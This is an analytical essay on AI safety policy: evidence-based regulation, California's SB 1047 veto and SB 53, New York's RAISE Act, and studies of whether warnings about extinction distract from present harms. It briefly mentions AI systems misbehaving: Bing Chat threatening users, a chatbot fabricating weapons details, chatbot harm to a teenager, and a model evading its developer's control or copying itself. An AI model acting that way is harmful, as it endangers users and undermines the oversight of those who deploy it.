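*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that waiting does not solve this problem, because the people best placed to produce the evidence often have reasons not to. After Bing Chat threatened some of its users in 2023, Microsoft patched the fault but never published a report on the cause. Lawyers commonly advise firms not to describe dangers in writing, since a plaintiff may later find what they wrote. Academic research doesn't fully make up for this, because much of it depends on money from the same companies.

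Casper and colleagues also see a precedent in tobacco and fossil-fuel companies, which delayed regulation for years by calling for more research. To show how similar the language is, they print three quotations without naming the speakers and invite readers to guess which one is about AI. One is from a doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965, another is from a 1990 paper against climate action, and the third is from a 2024 letter by members of Congress about an AI bill in California.

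*The California Report* describes both histories in more detail. A 1954 study by the American Cancer Society found a 52% higher death rate among smokers. That year, tobacco manufacturers paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty. The first federal rule, in 1966, required a single line on each packet saying that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". In 1968, a study commissioned by the American Petroleum Institute linked carbon dioxide to melting ice caps and rising seas. Twelve years later, the institute published a booklet that played down the risk.

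The remedy that Casper and colleagues propose depends on distinguishing substantive rules from process rules. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with AI, for instance by forbidding them to release certain models. Process rules govern how they do it, for instance by requiring them to register a model, assess its risks or report accidents. Casper and colleagues accept that ignorance can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, but argue that it is a reason to pass process rules sooner, because those rules produce the missing information and impose little burden if the danger turns out to be small.

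They list fifteen such measures, including outside risk assessments, whistleblower protections and a power for courts to compare companies' safety documents. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine, and the United States had adopted one, a government institute to study AI.

This is a good answer to anyone who opposes reporting duties because too little is known. It helps less with the harder decision of whether to forbid something, because it leaves open how much evidence would justify a ban. Companies may also resist a reporting duty because they expect stricter laws to follow from what they report. Casper and colleagues reply, correctly, that stricter laws would follow only if the information persuaded lawmakers, but this is unlikely to reassure a company that expects it to.

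### What can go wrong with a rule based on guesses

A legislator who wants to regulate dangerous models has to describe them in terms that a company can check. If nobody knows what makes a model dangerous, she has to choose a stand-in, such as the amount of computing used to train it. If the stand-in is poor, the law will burden harmless models and miss dangerous ones.

Computing thresholds that seemed sensible in 2023 are already becoming less reliable guides to how capable a model is. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and President Biden's 2023 executive order used a threshold of 10²⁶. According to *The California Report*, much of the recent progress has come from using more computing when a model runs, which neither threshold counts. The Chinese company DeepSeek also showed that a given level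 of performance now takes less computing than before.

Rules can also do unintended damage. The usual example is open models, which developers publish for anyone to download and modify. Developers can't supervise what others do with the copies, so if the law held them responsible for it, their safest course would be to stop publishing. Small companies and university researchers would then lose tools they couldn't afford to build. Compliance also costs large companies proportionately less than small ones, so people who distrust the big AI companies have as much reason as anyone to worry about these effects.

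None of this is a case for doing nothing. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, a 2024 article by seventeen researchers that Casper and colleagues quote, asks for a high standard of evidence only where policy is "highly committal". Casper and colleagues object that five of the seventeen had business interests that the article did not name. Readers should know about those interests, but they don't make the article's argument wrong.

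The comparison with tobacco is weakest on evidence, the point it is meant to illustrate. By 1965 researchers had counted deaths from smoking, and the industry was denying that record. No such record exists for AI catastrophe, so someone who says the evidence is thin may be right. Climate change is a closer match, because scientists predicted the damage before they could observe it. But they knew how carbon dioxide traps heat and could check their simulations against measured temperatures. ExxonMobil's own researchers predicted warming with 63% to 83% accuracy. Nobody has a comparable model of how an AI system might escape control.

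AI companies have also behaved differently from tobacco companies. Tobacco executives publicly denied their own scientists' findings, whereas in 2023 the heads of three leading AI companies signed a public warning about the risk of extinction from AI. *The California Report* explicitly does not attribute the tobacco and oil companies' motives to AI developers. Casper and colleagues also chose industries where the warnings proved right. Calls for more evidence must sometimes have prevented bad rules, but those cases are harder to find because the rules were never made.

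People also demand proof of present harms, such as discrimination, a standard example. Casper and colleagues quote Jacob Helberg, then an adviser at Stanford University, who opposed rules on discrimination by AI because there had been no "massive evidence" of it. He called such rules "a solution in search of a problem". A demand for proof can delay almost any rule, so the demand alone doesn't show that an official thinks the danger is remote.

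### SB 1047 and its opponents

California tested these arguments in 2024. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, published the outline of an AI safety bill in September 2023 and introduced it as Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047) in February 2024. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. According to the official summary reproduced in ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2024), a developer had to write a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down fully before starting to train it. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* lists annual audits, a duty to report incidents within 72 hours, a new oversight board and a public computing cluster called CalCompute.

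The bill also required developers to test whether a model could cause catastrophic harm and to take reasonable steps to prevent it. It forbade them to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. In Casper and colleagues' terms, it was largely a process law with one important substantive rule.

The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell and the lawyer Lawrence Lessig supported SB 1047. Their *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) called it the "bare minimum" for effective regulation. Opponents often attacked the bill as fantasy. A director of the technology industry group Chamber of Progress said in *SB 1047 passes amidst growing chorus of opposition* that it had more in common with *Blade Runner* or *The Terminator* than with the real world. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) called the bill's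 requirements "premature".

The most detailed criticism came from Representative Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat and her party's senior member on the House science committee. In a letter to Wiener dated 7 August 2024, she wrote that the bill was "heavily skewed toward addressing hypothetical existential risks" and largely ignored demonstrable risks such as misinformation, discrimination and deepfakes (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She saw "little scientific evidence" that advanced models would cause mass casualties.

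That is close to a pure example of what critics of the future-focused framing predict. A lawmaker hears a warning about systems more capable than today's, calls it hypothetical and recommends further study. But Lofgren had a second argument, which would apply however soon the disaster was expected. The bill made companies liable on the basis of tests and guidance that did not exist yet. Developers had no standard test for determining with confidence whether a model might cause a "critical harm", the bill's term for the disasters it covered.

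She also argued that the bill would discourage open models, citing a federal agency that had reviewed their risks a month earlier and advised the government to monitor them rather than restrict them. The quotation that Casper and colleagues compare with the tobacco testimony comes from a later letter, which she and other members of Congress sent to the state's governor on 15 August, but its wording closely follows this passage. In her letter to Wiener, she was referring to the agency's published review when she wrote of evidence, so the comparison with tobacco seems unfair to her on this point.

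On 19 August, Lofgren and Anna Eshoo, another California Democrat in the House, wrote to the speaker of the state assembly (Lofgren and Eshoo, 2024). To prevent AI-assisted weapons, they proposed instead controlling the physical tools that people need to make them. They wrote that a Californian law would not stop someone from publishing a model in another state, and that Californians could then download it. They feared that a law covering only a few large firms would give those firms the means to influence their regulator. They also thought states should defer to Congress on this subject.

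In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, Wiener (2024) rejected the word "hypothetical". He wrote that the bill addressed "severe and very tangible risks", such as new pathogens and cyberattacks that shut down the power grid, and did not focus on existential risks of the *Terminator* kind. He cited the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who expected advanced models to be able to create new pathogens soon, and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had identified biological weapons as a possible threat from their models.

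Accused of neglecting present harms, Wiener replied that about 30 other AI bills were still before the legislature, including bills on deepfakes and discrimination. California normally handles such problems in separate bills. He also corrected Lofgren on the shutdown rule, which applied only while a model remained in the developer's possession. He answered the objection about missing standards by pointing to a new federal draft and promises the companies had already made. He argued that legislators would never pass anything if they waited for the standards to become completely clear.

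Wiener made the stronger argument about neglect. He was less convincing on standards, because a draft and a set of voluntary promises don't tell a company how to prove that it has complied. He answered an opponent who called the risk unreal by talking about power grids and banks rather than extinction.

Most of California's legislators voted for SB 1047 even though they had heard for months that the danger was science fiction. The bill passed the Assembly by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, according to the encyclopedia entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Its eventual failure therefore wasn't due to a general inability of lawmakers to take a future danger seriously.

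### The veto message

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his message to the state senate, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur" before acting, and he disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve. He wanted safety protocols, "proactive guardrails" and severe consequences for bad actors. But he refused to accept a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities".

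Newsom did not explain the phrase. Read literally, it means measurements of how fast AI is improving and a forecast based on them. Researchers can supply both before anyone is hurt, so requiring them is much fairer than requiring proof of harm. METR's work on the length of tasks AI can complete is an obvious candidate.

Other parts of the message suggest a stricter standard. Newsom praised federal work to guard against "demonstrable risks" and mentioned that he had signed over a dozen bills on "specific, known risks" in the past month. He wrote of protecting the public from "real" and "actual" threats. A danger that nobody has yet observed is hard to call demonstrable or known. So he accepted that the state must act before a catastrophe, but parts of his message implied a need for evidence that might come only from one. He also didn't say how much analysis would be enough, so the bill's supporters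 had no target to meet.

He devoted more space to objecting that the bill selected models by size and cost. He thought smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, and that a law that ignored them could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill took no account of whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, so it would apply strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model. Business groups had made a related complaint in NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), which said the bill's fundamental problem was that it regulated the development of models instead of their misuse.

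### The expert report and the laws that followed

That same month, Newsom asked the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and the mathematician Jennifer Chayes to lead a group that would advise the state. They published their final report on 17 June 2025, almost nine months after the veto.

The group counted simulations, historical comparisons and attempts to provoke bad behaviour in tests as evidence, along with harms that people had already suffered. One of its comparisons was with the early internet, where researchers had warned about weak security for years before 1988. That year, a graduate student released a self-copying program, now known as the Morris worm, that compromised between 5% and 10% of connected machines within a day. Policymakers dealt with incidents one at a time, and by the time the internet became commercial, its insecure design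 was very hard to change.

The experts also listed what had changed since the veto. OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on a test in their field. Anthropic had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. This was roughly the analysis of AI's trajectory that Newsom had asked for, and it suggested that the danger was growing. The experts still disagreed about how likely the worst outcomes were, and they did not endorse any bill.

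They recommended that companies publish more about their safety practices, that the law protect whistleblowers and independent testers, and that developers report serious incidents to the government. One reason was that companies disclosed little. On a 2024 transparency index, the major developers scored an average of 31% for explaining how they reduce risks and 15% for explaining their models' effects on society.

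These proposals closely resemble those that Casper and colleagues had made four months earlier, yet Rishi Bommasani, one of the report's two lead writers, was the first author of the 2024 article they had criticised. People who disagreed about how much evidence a strict law needs readily agreed on a law to gather that evidence.

California then passed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), also by Wiener, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. New York's legislature had passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, that June. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it much closer to SB 53.

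| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Developers of models that cost over $100 million to train | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only if revenue exceeds $500 million | Much the same as SB 53 |
| Published safety plan | Required | Required | Required |
| Releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of catastrophe | Forbidden | No general ban | No general ban |
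| Annual outside audit | Required from 2026 | Not required | Not required |
| Ability to shut the model down | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
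| Main duties start | 1 January 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

### What the year bought

The veto delayed California's first safety duties for frontier AI by twelve months. Neither of the later laws includes the audits, the shutdown requirement or the ban on dangerous releases, so those are delayed indefinitely.

SB 53 is better than SB 1047 in some respects. Large developers must send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, which matters if the most dangerous systems appear inside a company before anyone else can use them. The law relies less on tests that don't exist, since a company must describe its own methods and then follow them. It also gives developers of open models much less reason to fear liability for what strangers do.

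SB 53 is weaker than SB 1047. A company that finds a serious danger in its model, reports it accurately and follows its own published plan may still be able to release the model. The largest fine is trivial for a company with billions in revenue. SB 1047's fines would have grown with the cost of the model, starting at around $10 million for the cheapest model it covered, if most of that model's cost was computing.

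Caution about the evidence can explain why the ban on dangerous releases was dropped, since nobody could say reliably which releases were dangerous. It doesn't explain the loss of the audits, because the expert group that reviewed the evidence had recommended outside checks. The group stressed that the state should "trust but verify", and considered outside assessment essential because developers alone could not fully understand their models' risks. The final law requires large companies to say how far they used outside evaluators, but does not require them to use any.

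New York's bill changed in a similar way. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 banned developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The amendments removed the ban and cut the fines by 90%. In both states, legislators voted for a substantive rule, but the governor would accept only process rules.

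Whether the wait was worthwhile depends on how well SB 1047 would have worked. The formula in the worked example on waiting implies that a one-year delay is worthwhile only if the later law is at least 15% more effective when the median time to dangerous AI is five years, or 3% when it is twenty-five. SB 53 could hardly be 15% more effective if SB 1047 had worked as its author intended, but it could easily be if companies had found SB 1047's tests impossible to apply, as Lofgren expected. SB 1047 never took effect, so nobody can check. But California could have commissioned the same experts with SB 1047 already in force and amended it when they reported.

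### Whether distance explains the veto

Newsom also objected to selecting models by size, but SB 53, which he later signed, selects them by the computing used in training and reserves its main duties for companies with large revenues. This weakens the objection as an alternative to distance in explaining his veto. The expert group had advised against relying on computing alone and had cautioned against ordinary measures of company size, since small firms can build influential models. A small, specialised model of the kind that worried Newsom in 2024 would also fall outside SB 53. Either he had changed his mind about thresholds, or he minded them less once the duties they triggered were light.

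The bill's opponents cared a great deal about federal primacy, the view that Congress rather than the states should regulate this subject. OpenAI took this position too (Fortune, 2024). Lofgren welcomed Newsom's veto and repeated that Washington should handle the issue (House Science Committee Democrats, *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto*, 2024). Federal primacy may help explain the pressure on Newsom, but it was not his reason for the veto. He wrote at the time that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing, and he signed SB 53 a year later, when Congress had still passed no general law on AI safety.

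Distance as an explanation for the veto has a similar problem. SB 53 addresses the same kind of danger as SB 1047. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident, and it expressly includes a model that evades its developer's control. Nothing like that had happened by September 2025, when Newsom signed the bill. If he had vetoed SB 1047 because the danger was hypothetical, we would expect him to have vetoed SB 53 too. The evidence had grown stronger in the meantime, which may have helped, but the law's demands on companies had changed more.

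The most likely explanation is therefore the burden on an industry that California was anxious to keep. Newsom began his message by noting that the state was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Distance may still have had an indirect effect, since an official to whom a danger seems unreal will accept only a rule that puts little burden on industry. The veto message isn't enough to tell whether it did, because an official who took the danger seriously but feared losing the companies would have made the same choice.

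Assembly Bill 2930, one of the bills Wiener had listed for Lofgren, is a rough comparison to SB 1047. It would have required developers and users of automated decision tools to assess the tools' impact, to protect people against discrimination. The bill addressed a present harm and would have burdened businesses. It died in the legislature at the end of August 2024, the same week that SB 1047 passed.

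## Whether warnings about the future crowd out present harms, and which message mobilises people

California's record on AI bills could support the view that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from harms people already suffer, or the opposite view. AB 2930, which addressed present harms, failed in the same week that the legislature passed SB 1047, which addressed catastrophic ones. Governor Newsom then vetoed SB 1047 and signed bills on deepfakes.

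If warnings about future AI risks distract from present harms, they may delay rules on fraud and discrimination, regardless of their effect on rules for advanced AI. The people who give these warnings also have a practical reason to study how the public reacts, because a different message might lead more voters to demand action.

### What the critics claim

*Nature*'s 2023 editorial against "doomsday" talk compared the warnings to "a magician's sleight of hand", a passage that Price quotes and criticises. Replying to the pause letter, DAIR argued that the distraction might do damage because people who think of AI as a powerful mind blame the machine for what goes wrong, when the company that built it is responsible. DAIR wanted the people whom AI already affects to have a say in the rules, such as artists whose work companies had taken and workers traumatised by filtering what the models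 produce. The linguist Emily Bender, a co-author of "Stochastic Parrots", later made the case again with DAIR's Alex Hanna in a magazine piece titled *Theoretical AI Harms Are a Distraction*.

The argument intensified again in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, replied that constant attention to such scenarios had made the situation worse. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* quotes Jack Stilgoe, a science policy expert at University College London, who warned that people who build regulations around a "future fantasy" lose sight of who holds power and give up on governing the technology they already have.

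Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026) argues that AI is dangerous now because it makes mistakes and people trust it anyway. In one of its examples, an American military analyst used a chatbot that spring to help write a report on a Chinese ship's cargo, and the chatbot invented components for a nuclear weapons programme. Planes had already taken off for an operation to board the ship when officials checked the report and cancelled the operation. Some of the article's other examples are harms that did occur, including an American strike that killed scores of Iranian schoolgirls after staff had relied on an AI tool to catch errors in the targeting data. But nobody died over the ship, and that story is alarming because a war between nuclear powers might have followed. Here the critic, too, is asking readers to worry about a catastrophe that hasn't happened.

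These writers make several different claims. Warnings about extinction might make the public worry less about bias and fraud, draw research money towards superintelligence, or lead legislators to write laws for the wrong problem. Some critics add that AI companies spread the warnings on purpose. Evidence against one of these claims may not count against the others.

### The headline experiments

The claim about the public is the easiest to test. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people. Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody took part twice.

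Participants in one group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to human existence. A second group read about immediate harms and a third about benefits, while a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that only the topic would differ between the groups that read them.

Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits on whether AI was capable of causing each outcome, how likely it was within ten years, and how significant it would be if it happened. The table shows how the existential headlines changed these ratings. The figures in brackets are p-values, adjusted for the number of tests. A low p-value means chance alone would rarely produce so large a difference.

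| What participants rated | February (scale 1–5) | May (scale 1–10) | June (scale 1–5) | June (scale 1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | +0.28 (under 0.01) | | +0.25 (0.01) | +0.31 (0.25) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | +0.18 (under 0.01) | | +0.12 (0.22) | +0.14 (0.56) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | | +0.36 (0.37) | | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact of immediate harm | | −0.42 (0.051) | | +0.11 (0.67) |

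Reading about extinction made people somewhat more willing to believe that AI could cause it. It did not consistently reduce their concern about immediate harms. Six of the seven estimates for those harms are increases, though most are too small to distinguish from zero. The exception came in the May experiment, where people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, as the distraction claim predicts. The adjusted p-value was just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The drop did not recur in the June experiment, which was larger and asked each person to rate every statement instead of one chosen at random.

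The February figures are harder to interpret than the others because respondents rated how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" a harm, which mixes up what AI could do with what it will do. Hoes and Gilardi noticed this and asked about likelihood and impact separately in the later experiments.

This is good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't stop people worrying about bias, but weaker evidence about attention, because someone can rate two dangers equally serious on separate scales and still spend all her time on one of them. The participants saw five headlines on a single occasion, whereas critics worry about years of coverage. The experiments also cannot show whether editors who run more stories about extinction run fewer about bias. Hoes makes a similarly limited claim in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future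 Scenarios*, where she says that discussion of long-term risks does not automatically come at the expense of present problems.

In all the groups, people thought AI more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is surprising because existential harms include human extinction. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 400 registered American voters and 120 AI experts about 18 scenarios. Both groups gave more intuitive answers, rating the existential scenarios much less likely than the others but much more damaging. The voters thought the existential scenarios more likely than the experts did, although only 120 of the 8,000 experts contacted took part. Improbability again seems a bigger obstacle than remoteness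 in time, and it seems to be one for experts as well as voters.

### Money, laws and the motives of companies

The claims about money, lawmakers and companies need other kinds of evidence. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out the distraction claim as a formal argument. The first premise is that existential warnings increase hype and investment, let technology executives dominate policy debates, help companies steer discussion towards the future, and lead politicians to propose laws for future AI. The second is that these effects, if they exist, pull effort away from present harms. The paper examines whether each effect exists, whether the warnings caused it, and whether it would distract anyone.

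Investment is an example of how the method works. Funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, so there is an effect to explain. But a simpler explanation than the warnings is that ChatGPT excited investors and alarmed other people at the same time. Even if the warnings did attract some of the money, companies could have spent it on present problems as well as future ones.

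Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the distraction claim is largely unsupported. One of them works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. Some of their evidence is thin. For instance, they cite Google's chief executive calling the biased output of its image generator "unacceptable" as evidence that companies don't steer discussion towards the future, but a company can apologise for a scandal and still prefer to talk about the future. They concede that trade-offs exist. Removing biased and abusive material from a model's training data might reduce discrimination without lowering the risk of extinction, so a laboratory with a limited budget may have to choose.

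Charities kept funding work on present harms after warnings about extinction became prominent. In August 2023, three months after the extinction statement, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, compared with $570,000 over five years in its 2021 grant. Ford also gave DAIR $1.1 million that month, and in November ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms. Swoboda and colleagues note that Google searches for AI ethics and its best-known advocates also held steady or rose in 2023. None of this shows what would have happened if nobody had warned about extinction, and charitable grants are small compared with what companies and governments spend on AI research.

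Between June and November 2023, members of Congress introduced bipartisan bills on deepfakes, workers' rights, election interference and several other present concerns. President Biden's executive order that October covered bias, fraud and lost jobs as well as the dangers of the most capable models. The best example of future risks crowding out present harms is Britain's AI Safety Summit that November, where three of the four discussions of risk concerned catastrophe or loss of control and one concerned democracy and fairness. The organisers said that national governments and existing international bodies could deal better with present harms. That is reasonable for a single summit, but it would be a poor excuse if organisers gave it every time.

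Introduced bills are only weak evidence of what legislators care about. A better measure would be the number of laws states enacted on each subject before and after the 2023 warnings. If the warnings had distracted legislators, laws on catastrophe should have displaced laws on deepfakes and discrimination. California's record for 2024 shows no such pattern. Narrow bills on fake images became law, while SB 1047, on catastrophic risk, and AB 2930, on discrimination by automated systems, both failed. The burden a bill places on industry seems to predict its fate better than whether the harm is present or future.

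Narayanan, who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, once accepted the argument that warnings about the future distract from present harms. When Hoes and Gilardi's results appeared, he said he had been wrong and had changed his mind more than a year before. He distinguished between distracting individuals and distracting the coalitions that lobby for laws, and thought neither had happened. In his view, the safety and ethics camps have often benefited from each other since Biden's order, even though they are generally unwilling to work together.

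The charge that AI firms deliberately frighten people is the hardest to test because it concerns motives. AI Now Institute's *AI's False Gods* (2025) argues that firms constantly promise artificial general intelligence within months because the promise attracts investors, and that such talk makes the technology seem inevitable. Bender told the BBC in May 2026 that the companies' alarming announcements were "part of this pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power" (Tech Policy Lab, *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says*, 2026).

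Swoboda and colleagues reply that tobacco and energy executives played down the dangers of their products, and that frightening legislators is a risky way to avoid regulation. They also cite a 2024 complaint by OpenAI whistleblowers, who alleged that the company's contracts discouraged staff from telling regulators about safety risks. Such contracts would be odd for a firm that wanted everyone to discuss the dangers, but a company could gain from vague talk about how powerful AI will become and still lose from a detailed account of what went wrong in its own laboratory. AI Now's argument explains why firms seeking investors say that general intelligence is near, but not why they would warn that it might cause human extinction.

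### Concern without priority

Even if extinction warnings don't weaken concern about other harms, they may fail to get anyone to act. Many people worry about AI, but it has low salience, the political science term for how high an issue ranks among the problems people think important. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) describes a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland). Respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment, among other problems. Yet in various polls around 60% of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that when the public ranks an issue this low, lobbyists and officials decide the outcome.

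People can want action on an issue even when its salience is low. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024 about AI, automation and jobs. Among those who had read no political message, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. Almost 43% of the whole sample said they intended to sign a petition on the subject, and at the end of the survey the researchers gave them a link to a real one. Signing takes about a minute, but only about 3% did so, including fewer than one in ten of those who had said they intended to.

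The other groups read a statement written as if by a political leader. A pessimistic one about job losses raised the share who wanted intervention by 6.7 percentage points, and one that balanced good and bad effects raised it by 4 points. An optimistic one lowered it by 2.6 points. But the optimistic and balanced statements each lowered willingness to sign a petition by about 3 points. Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicians who take up AI change what voters want but make them less likely to act on it.

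This suggests a reason for delay unrelated to distance. The statements had the most effect on people who had believed the opposite, so they brought voters closer together. A party looking for an issue that separates its supporters from its opponents' supporters would gain little from AI. Parties may also be reluctant to take a position while nobody knows who will gain and lose from the technology. The finding seems to conflict with Amodei's account, in which AI policy had become polarised by then. However, he was describing the dispute over catastrophic risk, and these statements were about the economy.

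### A contest between eighteen messages

Trippenbach and colleagues wanted to know which message would raise AI's salience. On 20 and 21 October 2025 they surveyed 1,063 American adults about 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. They used a method called maximum difference scaling. Each respondent answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages. Respondents therefore saw messages on each theme about ten times on average. A message scores well if people often choose it as the most compelling and seldom as the least.

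The method stops people from calling every danger very important, a common problem in opinion surveys. Messages about jobs scored highest on average. Those about children also did well, and more consistently than any other theme. Messages about weapons did moderately well, particularly among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Inequality and mental health did poorly, and existential risk came last. The paper's abstract puts it last "across all demographics", but in the detailed results it was worst or second-worst for most groups and fourth of the six among people aged 18 to 24.

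Trippenbach and his co-authors work for organisations that run or advise campaigns, so they have an interest in finding that better messages would help, but no obvious interest in finding that extinction is a bad message. They say early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act, and they think their community is unusual in that respect.

The survey ranked messages only relative to each other, so the existential messages might have persuaded many people and still ranked below the messages about jobs. The survey also did not measure whether anyone acted, and the petition experiment shows that what people intend to do can differ greatly from whether they sign. Because each theme had only three messages, a single bad one can distort the result. The average for mental health was low largely because of one message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real. Without it, the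 theme's average was about zero, meaning that people picked the other two as best and worst almost equally often.

The ranking of themes also does not fit a simple preference for present harms over future ones. Inequality and mental health are present harms, and they did badly. Job loss did best, but it is largely a fear about the future, since American unemployment was only 4.2% when Trippenbach and colleagues wrote. The theme of terrorists using AI to build a weapon of mass destruction, which has not yet happened, came in the middle. The themes that did best are ones respondents can connect with someone they know or with a danger they already understand.

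The date matters too, because a message that sounded far-fetched in October 2025 may sound less so after the events of 2026, including Coxon's resignation and the furious argument that followed it.

### Why extinction might put people off

The researchers propose three barriers: people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with information unconnected to their own lives. They acknowledge that no experiment has yet tested any of these in the case of AI.

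The idea about death comes from terror management theory, which holds that reminders of mortality make people defensive and more attached to their existing beliefs. On this account, a slogan such as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" catches people's attention but then leads them to dismiss it. But some stories about death have the opposite effect. In the paper's own data, Google searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, after conversations with a chatbot. Searches about AI and suicide surged, and searches about regulation rose with them. *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, also changed public opinion. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that its audience had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and that many remembered the Second World War. If that is right, death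 puts people off mainly when they cannot picture it, which makes the first barrier hard to separate from the third.

Poor intuition about exponential growth seems a weaker explanation. People who underestimate such growth should expect advanced AI to arrive later than it will, yet Americans in the Sentience Institute's survey expected it sooner than most specialists did. Some of them may still not have understood how quickly an AI that improves itself could change.

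The lack of a personal connection is the explanation that best fits the evidence. But creating that connection is probably not enough, since the As-If Machine's personal stories substantially raised support for policy in only one of two experiments. Trippenbach and colleagues similarly found that people in their focus groups cared deeply about their jobs but rarely connected the risk with politics, often seeing retraining as their own responsibility. The theme that won the message test may therefore worry people without prompting them to contact their representative. Menon and Zhang likewise found that forecasts of job losses did not change support for policies.

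Harm to children may be a better campaign theme. Few people would blame a grieving parent the way they might blame a laid-off worker for not retraining, and there is a company to hold responsible. Both American parties also treat children's safety as their concern. This is a guess from the pattern of results, since the test did not compare how many people each theme would bring to a protest or petition.

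A campaign needs to move only some people. Trippenbach and colleagues used their five-country survey to divide the public into twenty groups, and picked out two as promising. "Tech-Positive Urbanites", about 20 million people, use AI enthusiastically but fear for their own office jobs. "World Guardians", about 31 million, are older and more affluent, and worry more about society than about themselves; 60% of them think there is too little regulation of AI. Both groups vote and take part in civic action more than most people. But their worries differ, so an average over the whole population may be a poor guide to what would move either group.

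### Winning support through present harms

Trippenbach and colleagues recommend starting with the harms people already recognise and turning the resulting pressure, which they call "policy demand", into rules that also cover catastrophe. Some remedies for a specific harm, such as a chatbot encouraging a teenager to kill himself, also apply to other dangers. These include testing before release, independent audits, liability for harm, and protection for whistleblowers. Once a regulator has the staff and powers to check chatbots for one danger, it can check them for others. They cite environmentalism as a precedent, since separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy eventually merged into a lasting political cause.

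The same paper acknowledges that this may not happen. Campaigns could end with age limits for chatbots or a symbolic ban, which would satisfy the public without giving any regulator new abilities. Companies could also fight back by calling the campaigns a moral panic.

The European Union's ban on AI systems that make sexual images without consent took only about a year. No warning about superintelligence has produced a binding rule that quickly. But the ban doesn't require anyone to test whether a model can escape control, and the law that introduced it also postponed broader duties.

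Some remedies for present harms carry over to future dangers better than others. Whistleblower protection helps whether an employee has seen a chatbot harm a child or a model copy itself to another computer, while age limits help only in the first case. Testing carries over partly. A test of how a chatbot responds to a distressed teenager doesn't show whether it could help design a virus, which takes different experts to find out. A law written in response to customer harm will tend to apply only once a product goes on sale, so it would miss systems that a company uses only for its own research unless lawmakers had planned for them.

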